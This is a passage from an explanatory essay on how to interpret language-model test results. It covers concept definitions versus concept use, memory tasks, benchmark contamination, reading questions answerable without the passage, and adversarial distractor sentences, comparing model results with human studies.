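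Bad labels and awkward constraints probably don't account for all the mistakes. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that it did not rhyme. Four of the twelve literary concepts depend on sound or syllables, and a model that works on written text receives no sound. That may explain some of these mistakes, but they still count as failures if the question is whether the model can use the concept of a rhyme scheme.

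### People who can define a concept and not use it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested no people. They considered the objection that people might fail these tasks too, and answered it by presenting selected mistakes that, in their judgement, a person who understood the concept would not make. Their summary for general readers goes further, describing the tasks as ones that anybody with true understanding "would handle easily". The LessWrong post calls for a human comparison, with a guess that people's failure rate would be below 20 to 30 per cent. Mancoridis and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the post.

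Research on mathematics teaching suggests what a human comparison might show. In the 1980s, Vinner and Dreyfus gave a questionnaire about functions to 271 college students and 36 schoolteachers. A function is any rule that pairs each element of one set with exactly one element of another. Stevens recounts in *Concept Image* that some of them stated this definition correctly and then ignored it. Some respondents rejected a graph because it had a break or changed character halfway along, though the definition allows both.

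Psychologists of mathematics explain this by distinguishing a person's concept definition, the words that specify the concept, from her concept image, everything she associates with it. People often classify by the image rather than the definition. Michael Ward bet his colleague Barbara Edwards that students would do better with abstract algebra, where words like "coset" have no everyday associations. They interviewed eight of his students, who had the written definitions in front of them throughout. Asghari reports in *Surprises from mathematics education research* that Ward lost. When given an unfamiliar way of multiplying cosets, the students used operations they already knew instead, such as multiplying out brackets.

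*Interactions between defining, explaining and classifying* reports a larger experiment, in which Alcock and Simpson tested 132 first-year students at a highly ranked British university on increasing and decreasing sequences, which their course had covered four weeks earlier. Each student classified fifteen sequences, and most also defined or explained the terms. Students who wrote better definitions tended to classify better, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.34. Students who first explained the terms misclassified 11 per cent of the sequences on average, compared with 17 per cent for those who first wrote a definition, 21 per cent for those who first read the official one, and 29 per cent for those who classified first.

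These percentages are not a human baseline for the models' 27.5 per cent, because the concepts were different, many of the sequences were chosen to be atypical, and the averages include students whose definitions were poor. But they do make it very unlikely that a correct definition is a keystone for people, in the strict sense that nobody who misunderstands a concept could define it correctly. Williams and Roop (2025), in *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, judge whether a person has learned a concept by whether she can tell new examples from non-examples, not by her definition.

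The human mistakes do support another part of the keystone argument, the claim that people's misunderstandings are few and predictable. A teacher who knows that students expect graphs to be unbroken can put a broken one in the test. But in an earlier study that Alcock and Simpson describe, some students sorted sequences in ways that fitted no single criterion, even with the definitions in front of them.

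Mancoridis and colleagues tried to strengthen the keystone by requiring correct classifications as well as a correct definition. They then judged whether a model understood the concept by its answers to ten further questions. The average was 0.19 with the definition alone and 0.40 with four correct classifications added. They call the gain modest, but the standard is severe if all ten answers have to be right. Someone with an independent 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Without people's scores, it's hard to say whether 0.40 is bad.

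### Models that mark their own answers

A further experiment replaces the human markers with the model itself. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions and answers them. In a separate prompt, the same model marks each answer. Because it might mark everything correct, it also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer and marks that too. Mancoridis and colleagues count a failure whenever the mark differs from the expected one.

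The average rate across nine models was 0.62, again on the doubled scale, so about 31 per cent of the marks were unexpected. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate, 0.36, and Gemini 2.0 the highest, 0.86.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding. When a model rejects its own answer, it has made a mistake either in answering or in marking. Their example is a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. The model correctly called them third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. The count misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and approves it, so the true number of mistakes should be higher than the number of disagreements.

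That reasoning gives a minimum for mistakes of any kind, and some mistakes have little to do with the concept. A model can miscount generations, write a question with two defensible answers, or insert an "error" that leaves the answer correct. A correct answer to the starting question is also a weak keystone, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The minimum applies only to the 31 per cent, because the doubled figure is not a share of answers.

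A simpler experiment tested whether models agree with themselves. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, and later classified what they had written. They contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so in 32 per cent of cases, but o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to work through problems in steps before answering, did so in fewer than 2 per cent. A model that contradicts itself has no single interpretation that a teacher could identify and correct. If it had a stable but wrong idea of a slant rhyme, it would agree with itself every time, and a well-chosen question could reveal the mistake.

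The LessWrong post points out that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, puzzlingly did worse than DeepSeek-V3 at marking its own answers, with a rate of 0.50 against 0.38, even though it contradicted itself less. One possible explanation is that a more capable model inserts subtler errors, which are then harder for it to detect.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. The physics audit gives indirect evidence that the gap has narrowed. GPT-5.6-Sol answered more than 90 per cent of the corrected questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and solving hard physics problems requires using concepts rather than reciting them. But these problems were well posed and had definite answers, and one success in four attempts is a lenient standard.

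Results also depend on how researchers question a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites findings by the evaluation group METR that, on some tasks, how testers drew out a model's abilities affected results much more than which version of the model they tested. The failure rates from 2025 therefore can't be applied to current models. Whatever the exact rates, systems that could define a concept sometimes misused it, so a good definition alone doesn't establish that a model understands.

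### When the words of a question change

Paraphrase can also be a test of reading, as it was for the Illinois pupils. In 2019, researchers at Google released PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that have nearly identical words but only sometimes mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", for example, share every word but differ in meaning. Models trained on earlier collections did badly on such pairs, because in those collections shared words had been a good guide to shared meaning. High scores on the earlier collections had therefore been poor evidence that a model could recognise a paraphrase. The models improved greatly after training on PAWS, but this improvement was harder to interpret, since it might not carry over to pairs built in some other way.

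Researchers can also ask the same question in different words and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) had models complete the same factual statement in several wordings, and the models often gave different answers. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the reasoning behind the test still holds. If a model answers one wording correctly and gets another with the same meaning wrong, the correct answer is better evidence that the model can handle that wording than that it knows the fact.

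Stable answers are weaker evidence than they look, because a model can be consistently wrong or may have seen every common wording in training. The test is most useful when the rewording is new and the right answer is known. Even then, examiners shouldn't expect perfect consistency from someone who understands. In Alcock and Simpson's experiment, the quality of students' answers did not depend significantly on whether they were told to define "increasing" carefully or asked what it meant. But the order of the tasks mattered. Students who explained the term before classifying averaged 1.31 marks out of 2 for their explanations, while those who explained it afterwards averaged 0.72, although both groups had attended the same course.

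## Recall: memory tests, and exams that assume nobody has memorised the answers

Memory tests ask people to reproduce what they have just seen or heard, such as a row of digits or a story. Most school and professional exams are not memory tests, but they assume that candidates have not memorised the questions and answers in advance. Both are harder to interpret when a language model takes them, because it can usually still read the material during a memory test and may have trained on an exam's questions long before taking it.

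### Why people remember what they understand

People forget the wording of a sentence much sooner than its meaning. In an experiment that the psychologist J. S. Sachs published in 1967, 96 people listened to recorded passages. After each one they heard a test sentence and judged whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage. When the test came right after the original sentence, they were good at noticing any change. After another 80 to 160 syllables, they were little better than chance at noticing changes of form, such as a switch from active to passive, but they still noticed changes of meaning.

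The Illinois test of copied, paraphrased and altered sentences is based on this result. Pupils' scores on it correlated with their marks on standard reading comprehension tests, at 0.73 in a group of 54 and 0.49 in a group of 42. In *A Sentence Verification Technique for Measuring Reading Comprehension*, Royer, Hastings and Hook (1979) warn that figures from such small groups are unstable.

Understanding also helps people store a text. In 1972, Bransford and Johnson tested this with passages that make little sense without a clue to the topic. The revision site InThinking describes one experiment in which some participants learned that a paragraph was about washing clothes before they heard it, and others only afterwards. Everyone had five minutes to write down what they remembered, and two judges counted how many of the paragraph's 18 ideas each person recalled. In a companion experiment,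 people who saw an explanatory picture before the passage recalled an average of 8.0 ideas, while those who saw no picture recalled 3.6. People who saw a picture with only part of the context recalled just 4.0, according to a study guide, Nail IB's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension*.

Chess gives a similar result without any text. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed three players, from novice to master, a series of positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. The master did far better than the novice with positions from real games, but not with pieces scattered at random. In later experiments, strong players usually kept a small advantage even on random boards, so some of their advantage does not depend on meaningful positions.

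These experiments support the teacher's inference from recall to comprehension, because people who don't understand the material find it hard to recall much of it. The inference from recognition is weaker, because a reader can recognise a sentence without knowing how it fits into the story. In an online experiment reported in *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (Georgiou and Can, 2023), people recalled much less when the stories were scrambled, but recognised parts of them about as well.

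### When the text is still there

A language model works from the text in its context window, which holds the instructions, any passage the user supplies and the conversation so far. A mechanism called attention lets the model draw on any of this text as it produces each word of its answer. Unless the experimenter deletes the passage, a memory test is therefore an open-book test for the model, which could copy out the passage without understanding it.

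Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People had three or five minutes to read a story, depending on the task, and one minute to study each map, before it disappeared from the screen. The models received the same material as text in the prompt. The table gives average scores on eight of the tasks, with the models given ordinary instructions.

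| Task | People | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Longest row of digits repeated (of 20) | 6.88 | 20 for every model |
| Longest row of digits reversed (of 20) | 5.90 | 9.08 to 20 |
| Similarity of recalled story to original | 0.604 | 0.683 to 1.000 |
| Questions on facts in a passage (of 10) | 7.08 | 9.94 to 10 |
| Questions mostly on the order of events (of 10) | 7.96 | 9.22 to 9.80 |
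| Routes on a memorised map (of 15) | 10.98 | 12.88 to 15 |
| Combining items by memorised recipes (of 15) | 12.57 | 10.58 to 15 |
| N-back, share correct | 0.866 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

A computer program calculated how similar each recalled story was to the original, and several models scored 1.000 or just below it. A person would need an exceptional memory to reproduce a whole story that closely after five minutes, but a model can do it by copying, which requires no grasp of who did what or why. The human average of 0.604 doesn't mean that people understood 60 per cent of the story, since someone can follow a story perfectly and retell it in different words.

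The map and recipe tasks require more than copying. A map might connect five places by a few roads, and the model has to pick which of several routes is possible. Most of the models got every route right, so they did more than repeat what they had read. But the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, answered all the factual questions correctly and scored only 10.58 on the recipes, below the human average. It made mistakes in combining the recipes even though they were in its context. The problems were also tiny, with at most six places or seven items, and Wang and colleagues note that a longer context window does not guarantee that a model will find what it needs there.

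Repeating digits backwards is an even simpler way to separate having access to information from being able to use it. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six openly available models rows of 7 to 50 digits, with 30 variations of the prompt. All six repeated even the longest rows in order almost perfectly. When asked to reverse them, the smaller models became less accurate once the rows reached 15 to 20 digits.

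In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider group of 54 models, some of them very small. When repeating nine digits forwards, the models averaged 0.750 and people averaged 0.327. When repeating three digits backwards, the models averaged only 0.611, while people averaged 0.961. It is reasonable to assume that a person who can repeat nine digits can also reverse three, because the difficult part for people is holding the digits in mind. That assumption is a poor one for these models. Hou and colleagues point out that scores obtained with the digits still visible do not measure memory capacity.

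### Limited memory or misread instructions?

A model can also do badly on a memory test for reasons other than forgetting. Researchers have mainly debated this for the n-back task, in which a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. In a 2-back task with the sequence G, V, G, the last letter is a match. People find the task much harder as n rises, because they have to keep updating the letters they hold in mind.

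Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of three levels. Their measure was sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"), which allows for a tendency to say "match" too often:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true matches that the test-taker reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches wrongly reported as matches. d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who reports 69 per cent of matches and wrongly reports 31 per cent of non-matches has a d′ of about 1, and someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. GPT-3.5's d′ fell to about 1 at 3-back. Gong and colleagues concluded that the model had a working memory capacity of about three, strikingly similar to people's.

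Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, reused the letter sequences but had each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one, which showed which task it was performing. At 2-back, the weakest models named the right letter at most 15 per cent of the time. The model they examined most closely nearly always named the letter one place back, so it was doing a 1-back task almost perfectly. A psychologist would explain the instructions again to a volunteer who did this, but the model failed to give two correct responses in a row even after ten short demonstrations with feedback.

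Mid-performing models, including GPT-3.5, tended to start with the right task and drift towards an easier one. When Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers earlier in one such model's record, it became more likely to keep giving them. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99 per cent of the time at 2-back. After practice examples of increasing difficulty, it judged 85 per cent of letters correctly at 10-back, far beyond the supposed limit of three.

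Misread instructions do not explain every low score. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models and found that the median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.52 at 6-back. A different n-back rule fitted the answers better than the correct one in only 14 of 90 cases, all from small models at 4-back or above. The prompt showed the correct answers to earlier letters, which prevented the drift that Hu and Lewis had seen. But chat versions of some models showed the same decline when they received one letter per turn.

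Many errors involved lures, letters that match an earlier letter at a nearby but wrong distance. Gong found that a simple statistical classifier reading a model's internal activity could tell true matches from lures almost perfectly at 2-back, while the models' own answers separated them only slightly better than chance. The model's internal activity therefore contained the position of the matching letter, but the model made little use of it when answering.

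Gong found support for this explanation by partly erasing the identity of the other letters from the models' internal activity while leaving the target letter alone. Sensitivity rose in 42 of 43 comparisons, and in the largest model it rose from 1.60 to 3.38 at 3-back. Sharpening the models' attention, which should have helped if they were attending to the wrong letter, made very little difference. The result shows that performance can decline in a human-like way without any forgetting. The models were old and had at most 14 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026.

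The n-back scores of Wang and colleagues unintentionally support the same point. Their paper describes the models' memory as near-perfect on all ten tasks, yet one version of Qwen3 scored 0.000 on n-back and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.315. A test-taker who had forgotten every letter could guess "same" or "different" and be right some of the time, so a score of zero points to a problem with the instructions or the answer format. The Qwen3 model's score rose to 0.848 when the models could keep only four short notes and had to answer from those, so a shortage of memory is unlikely to explain its score of zero.

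### Exams that the model may have seen

Exam boards keep questions secret until the exam because candidates who had seen them could memorise the answers. Old papers are less of a worry because a candidate cannot memorise thousands of questions and answers, and practising on them usually teaches her some of the subject. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, removes this protection against memorised answers. It can happen unintentionally, since developers collect much of that data from the web.

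An article on the technology site VentureBeat describes an early sign of memorisation. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces from before 2021, roughly when its training data ended, and much worse on more recent ones. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found that GPT-4, given only a problem's title, could in some cases produce a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

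A comparison of old and new questions is convincing only if the new ones are no harder. Suppose that a model answers 80 per cent of the old questions and 50 per cent of the new ones. If people score 65 and 55 per cent on the same two sets, the new questions are 10 points harder for people, and the part of the model's drop that difficulty does not explain is

(80 − 50) − (65 − 55) = 20 points

This calculation assumes that the new questions are harder for the model by the same amount as they are for people. Testing a second model whose training data ended before either set appeared would help check this assumption.

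Researchers can also rewrite the questions, for example by changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the new version, while one that solves the problem should do about as well as before. The new version must not be harder than the original, which researchers can check by giving both to people. Changing only the names or the phrasing is a weaker check, because a model that recognises the problem can still give the remembered answer and be correct.

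The most direct way to test whether a model has memorised a question is to give it the beginning and see whether it can supply the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) did this with MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, was given the first 60 per cent of each problem. It reproduced the remaining text exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases. It also answered 53.6 per cent of the problems correctly without seeing the whole question.

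Memory of the test is by far the best explanation for this result. Some problems have predictable endings, but those would also have helped Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, which completed only 3.8 per cent of the same problems and answered 2.4 per cent correctly. Wu and colleagues also tried problems from a collection published after the Qwen model's release. The Qwen model completed none of them and answered 2 per cent correctly, though a special talent for guessing the ends of mathematics problems should have carried over to the new collection.

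A person with the same advantage would be able to read the opening words of about 273 of the 500 problems and recite the rest exactly. She would also know most of the answers. MATH-500 is a selection from a public collection of 12,500 problems, and a candidate would not know in advance which of them to learn. To be equally well prepared for any selection, she would have to memorise more than 6,800 problems, and examiners take no precautions against a candidate who has done that.

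If a model can complete a test question from part of its text, that is strong evidence that it trained on the question. Failure to complete it does not rule out contamination, because the training data may have included a translation, or a discussion of the answer without the full question. Completing a question also does not show how the model would solve the problem if given all of it. The Qwen model, for example, may have been able to work out many of the answers that it also remembered.

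Even a question that appears nowhere in the training data may closely resemble one that does. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for a model piecing together an answer from similar questions and answers. Students do this too, and teachers encourage it by setting practice papers. But a student has seen perhaps a few hundred similar problems and soon meets one they don't cover, whereas a model may have seen enough to cover every question on an ordinary exam.

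A high mark on a published exam is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems of that kind, unless the examiner has ruled out memorisation by using new questions that differ enough from the published ones. Contamination leaves open whether the model has the ability, just as a student who saw a leaked paper might have passed without it.

Accurate recall of a supplied passage similarly fails to show that a model has understood it, but it does show that the model has access to the text and can find the relevant part. That is enough for some purposes, such as copying the exact wording of a termination clause from a long contract. A lawyer who wants the system to tell her whether the clause lets her client leave early has to test it on similar questions about contracts, using ones she already knows the answers to.

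## Reading comprehension questions, and what can be answered without reading

Whether a termination clause lets a client leave early is a reading comprehension question, because the lawyer has to work out what the clause implies. School and college reading tests ask for the same skill on a smaller scale. A test writer chooses a passage, writes questions that should depend on it, and adds wrong options that will attract candidates who misread. Here is an invented passage:

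> The harbour at Lindvik usually freezes in early January, and the ferry to Skarn then stops until spring. Last winter the ice did not come until February. The ferry still stopped on 3 January, because the captain had broken her wrist.

| Option | Why does the ferry usually stop in January? | Why did the ferry stop on 3 January last winter? |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | The harbour freezes. | The captain was injured. |
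| B | The water gets too warm. | The harbour had frozen. |
| C | The days get too long. | The ice came late. |
| D | The tickets sell out. | Too few people bought tickets. |

Anyone who knows about northern winters can answer the question about the usual stop without the passage. For the question about last winter, the same knowledge suggests ice, which is wrong. Ice will also tempt a candidate who reads the opening sentence and skims the rest. "The ice came late" is true but doesn't explain why the ferry stopped. *STARC* (2020), a scheme for writing reading questions, requires a wrong option like this, which uses information from the passage but doesn't answer the question.

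Passage dependence is the extent to which a correct answer depends on having the passage. A simple measure is the percentage of test-takers who answer correctly with the passage minus the percentage who answer correctly without it. If 95 per cent of pupils correctly explain the usual stop with the passage and 90 per cent do so without it, the passage dependence is 5 points. If the figures for last winter's stop are 85 and 15 per cent, the passage dependence is 70 points.

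These figures depend on the pupils as well as the question. A child who has never heard of a frozen harbour may need the passage for both answers. A language model has trained on far more text than any pupil could read, so it may need the passage for fewer questions than the test writer expects.

### Students who never saw the passage

People can also score well above chance without reading the passages. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, found this in two experiments with 197 college students, who saw only the questions and options. A Roanoke Times editorial, *Reading Part/ Guessers May Do OK on SAT Test* (1991), gives Katz's figures as 38 per cent correct on the SAT then in use and 43 per cent on a new version planned for 1994. Blind guessing among five options would give 20 per cent.

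To see how large the advantage is, suppose that the students knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest blindly. Then

k + (1 − k)/5 = 0.38

and k is 0.225. They did as well as someone who knew more than a fifth of the answers before the test began.

Students who did well without the passages tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and questions that were hard without the passages tended to be hard with them. Katz and colleagues concluded that scores on the reading section depended substantially on things unrelated to understanding the passages. Lawrence Hecht, a senior scientist at the College Board, which runs the SAT, replied that reading comprehension includes getting meaning from the questions and answers too.

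Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked verbally able pupils at eight secondary schools how they chose their answers without the passages. Most often, they looked for answers consistent with the other questions, or reconstructed the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions. These methods also worked better than most others. According to Education Week (1994), the researchers compared 350 pupils who had no passages with 10,000 who did, and the gap on individual questions was at most 21 percentage points. That probably understates how much the passages helped, because the pupils without them were unusually good with words.

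Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, defended the test with evidence that people who haven't read a passage guess better when they see more questions about it. They argued that guessers work out a coherent theme from the questions, much as readers do from a passage, so their success does not make the test invalid. A later study of the revised test, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, again found scores far above chance and judged more than 60 per cent of the questions flawed. The College Board now pairs each short SAT passage with a single question, so guessers can no longer combine information from several questions.

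A pupil who can reconstruct a missing passage from five questions is probably a good reader, so her mark is still some evidence of her ability, though it doesn't show that she read the passage. Examiners can usually ignore this difference with pupils, who normally read the passage they are given. But the link between guessing well and reading well was found in students and may not hold for models.

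### Taking away the passage or the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran the same experiment on neural networks in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* They trained the networks on several popular reading tests and then on altered versions of those tests. In the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random text that still contained the possible answers. In the passage-only version, they kept the passage and assigned the questions at random.

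| Test | Complete | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN news | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, the network reads twenty sentences from a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. It filled in missing verbs slightly better without the twenty sentences. In Who-did-What, the network reads a news article and chooses which person's name is missing from another article about the same events. It was right more than half the time without knowing which sentence it had to complete. The CNN test was harder to answer without the full input, perhaps because its designers had replaced all the names with anonymous labels.

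SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, needs more explanation because of its later fame. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The F1 score gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with an accepted one:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the system's words that are in the accepted answer, and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that the system gave. If the accepted answer is "broken wrist" and a system answers "captain had broken her wrist", P is 2/5, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.57. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

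Kaushik and Lipton praised SQuAD as unusually well designed because their network scored only 4.0 without the passage. But that network had not trained on a large part of the web. A current language model may remember the Wikipedia article that a question is about, so the 2018 score does not show that such a model needs the passage.

They tested no people, though the SAT studies had already shown how well people could do without the passages. Questions written by teachers can also be guessed. Those in *RACE* (2017) come from examinations that instructors wrote to test students' reading, with four options each. *STARC* reports that the language model RoBERTa answered nearly half of them correctly without the passage, and 40.0 per cent with neither the passage nor the question.

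Partial-input tests like these measure how much a test-taker can score without the missing part. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with the passages and 45 without them. It must have got at least 45 of those 90 wrong without the passages, so the passages made a difference there. The other correct answers could have come from reading, from background knowledge or from both. A model that can answer a question without the passage may still have read the passage when it was there, just as a pupil who could have guessed that the harbour freezes may still have read the sentence about it.

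Much stronger models can still answer multiple-choice questions with part of the input missing. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) used three collections of science and general knowledge questions that have no passages, and gave 12 models only the answer options. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 chose the correct option for 55.7 per cent of the questions in ARC, a collection of school science questions.

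Balepur and colleagues also sorted 180 pieces of the models' written reasoning on ARC by strategy. Sometimes a model used a superficial clue. Given the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the other items belonged in a kitchen. This was the right answer to the question, which was about heat-producing reactions, but when the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model chose the glass bottle.

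More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the original in meaning 83 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it chose wrongly. Pupils had used much the same method to reconstruct missing SAT passages. A model's written reasoning may not fully explain how it reached an answer, but these traces passed several checks, including whether they mentioned clues the researchers had planted. A high score without the question can therefore come from considerable skill, though not the skill the test writer intended to measure.

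### Adding a sentence that almost answers the question

Another experiment keeps the passage and the question but adds a distracting sentence. For example, an experimenter could add "The ferry to Alvik stopped on 4 February because its engine had caught fire" to the Lindvik passage. It shares several words with the question about the ferry to Skarn but is about a different ferry and date. A system that looks for the sentence most like the question may give the engine fire as its answer.

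In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) automated this for SQuAD. Their program changed important words in the question, invented an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Online workers then corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the right answer. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system correctly answered "John Elway". After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered "Jeff Dean".

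The study tested 16 published systems and, for comparison, took the majority answer from groups of three people. The table gives F1 scores. The middle figure for the systems is the average of their 16 published scores.

| Passage | People | Systems (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| One added sentence, chosen at random | 89.2 | 46.6 |
| Whichever added sentence did most harm | 79.5 | 36.4 |

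The bottom row exaggerates how easily the sentences distracted people. It uses the worst result from up to five versions of each question, so random mistakes add up. A group that makes a random mistake on 5 per cent of questions will make at least one mistake in five attempts about 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). With only one sentence, chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29.

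This is better evidence about how the systems read than a test without the passage would be, because they still had the passage. Adding a sentence that left the right answer unchanged was enough to mislead them, so many of their earlier correct answers must have depended on matching words or types of answer. An examiner can usually assume that a person who finds John Elway in the original paragraph has noticed which game the question is about, but that assumption was wrong for these systems.

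Training on similar examples made systems much harder to fool in this way, but as with the PAWS sentence pairs, the improvement might not carry over to new kinds of distractors.

### The reports of above-human reading in 2018

Six months after Jia and Liang's experiment, two companies' systems passed the human score on SQuAD. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that 82.44% of the answers from Alibaba's system and 82.650% of those from Microsoft's exactly matched an accepted answer, against 82.304% for people. CNN reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

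Two weeks later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined that claim in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018). It pointed out that the answer was always in the paragraph, so a system could find it and copy it. The human score was also a poor measure of how well people read. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, explained that researchers had collected it to check the quality of the questions. In one case, someone gave "Edinburgh" as the home of the Scottish Parliament while two others answered "Scottish Parliament building", and the disagreement lowered the human score. The workers who answered earned six cents an answer and were encouraged to spend only 24 seconds on each question.

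Two of SQuAD's four creators and a colleague soon rejected the broader conclusion. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argued that a system could succeed by choosing the text that seemed most related to the question, because the passage always contained an answer. They added 53,775 questions that the passage didn't answer, though it contained a tempting wrong answer to each. For example, one paragraph mentioned a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, and a new question asked for the treaty's name.

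The best system they tested had an F1 score of 85.8 on the original test and 66.3 on the new one, SQuAD 2.0. People scored 89.5 on the new test. A program that always answered "no answer" would have scored 48.9. The large gap supported their objection, because a careful reader who can find an answer can normally also notice when there isn't one.

Later systems also passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, put the margin at 4.1 points but showed that human scores on such tests were still unreliable. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, researchers often scored people on a small sample of the questions and systems on all of them. Some official answers were also wrong. One passage described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer key gave "true"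 as the answer to whether washing your hair with it was bad. On that question, a system that has learned the habits of the people who wrote the key may outscore a careful reader.

The 2018 scores showed that programs had become very good at finding answers in short paragraphs. Reporters claimed more than that because they assumed that a program with this skill would also have the other skills involved in reading, as people usually do.

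### Passages that contradict what the model knows

If a passage agrees with what a model learned in training, a correct answer could come from the passage or from training. Researchers can separate the two by changing a fact in the passage. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, did this with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer without any text. In one passage, Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. In the contradicting version, she fought for immigrants' rights, and in an imaginary version, "the Zogloxians" fought for women's rights.

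All the models tested scored perfectly or nearly so when the passage agreed with what they had learned in training. When the passage contradicted it, GPT-3.5 scored below 70, and so did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. The models often gave the answer they had learned, or declined to answer. On the imaginary passages, every model again scored nearly perfectly.

The low scores on contradicting passages are therefore poor evidence that the models couldn't understand them. The sentences in the imaginary version were just as simple. A model may have understood the passage and still given the answer it took to be true, as a person might if she thought "immigrants" was a misprint. Basmov and colleagues report no human scores on these three versions, so we don't know how often people would do this. The imaginary version is the better test of reading, because background knowledge doesn't supply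 the answer or conflict with it.

It also showed that the models handled plain positive and negative statements well but made many more mistakes with possibilities and conditions. For example, "Zorg could have been a stew" doesn't establish what Zorg is, so the correct response is that the text doesn't answer the question. When such sentences were about real things, even models that had ignored their background knowledge on plain statements often relied on that knowledge.

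Conflicts between a text and a model's own knowledge still affected models tested in 2025. In *Task Matters* (2025), every model did worse when it had to give an answer that contradicted what it knew, except on tasks that required no knowledge. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) cites a study by Ming and colleagues in which state-of-the-art models struggled with passages containing false statements.

Models can also rely on a passage too much. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) examines systems that look up documents before answering, which can follow a document even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Following the passage earns the mark on a comprehension test, but a doctor asking about a drug needs the system to detect that the document is wrong. A score on such passages is evidence of how well a model reads only if the prompt makes clear which behaviour the examiner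 wants.

### What recent models can do without shortcuts

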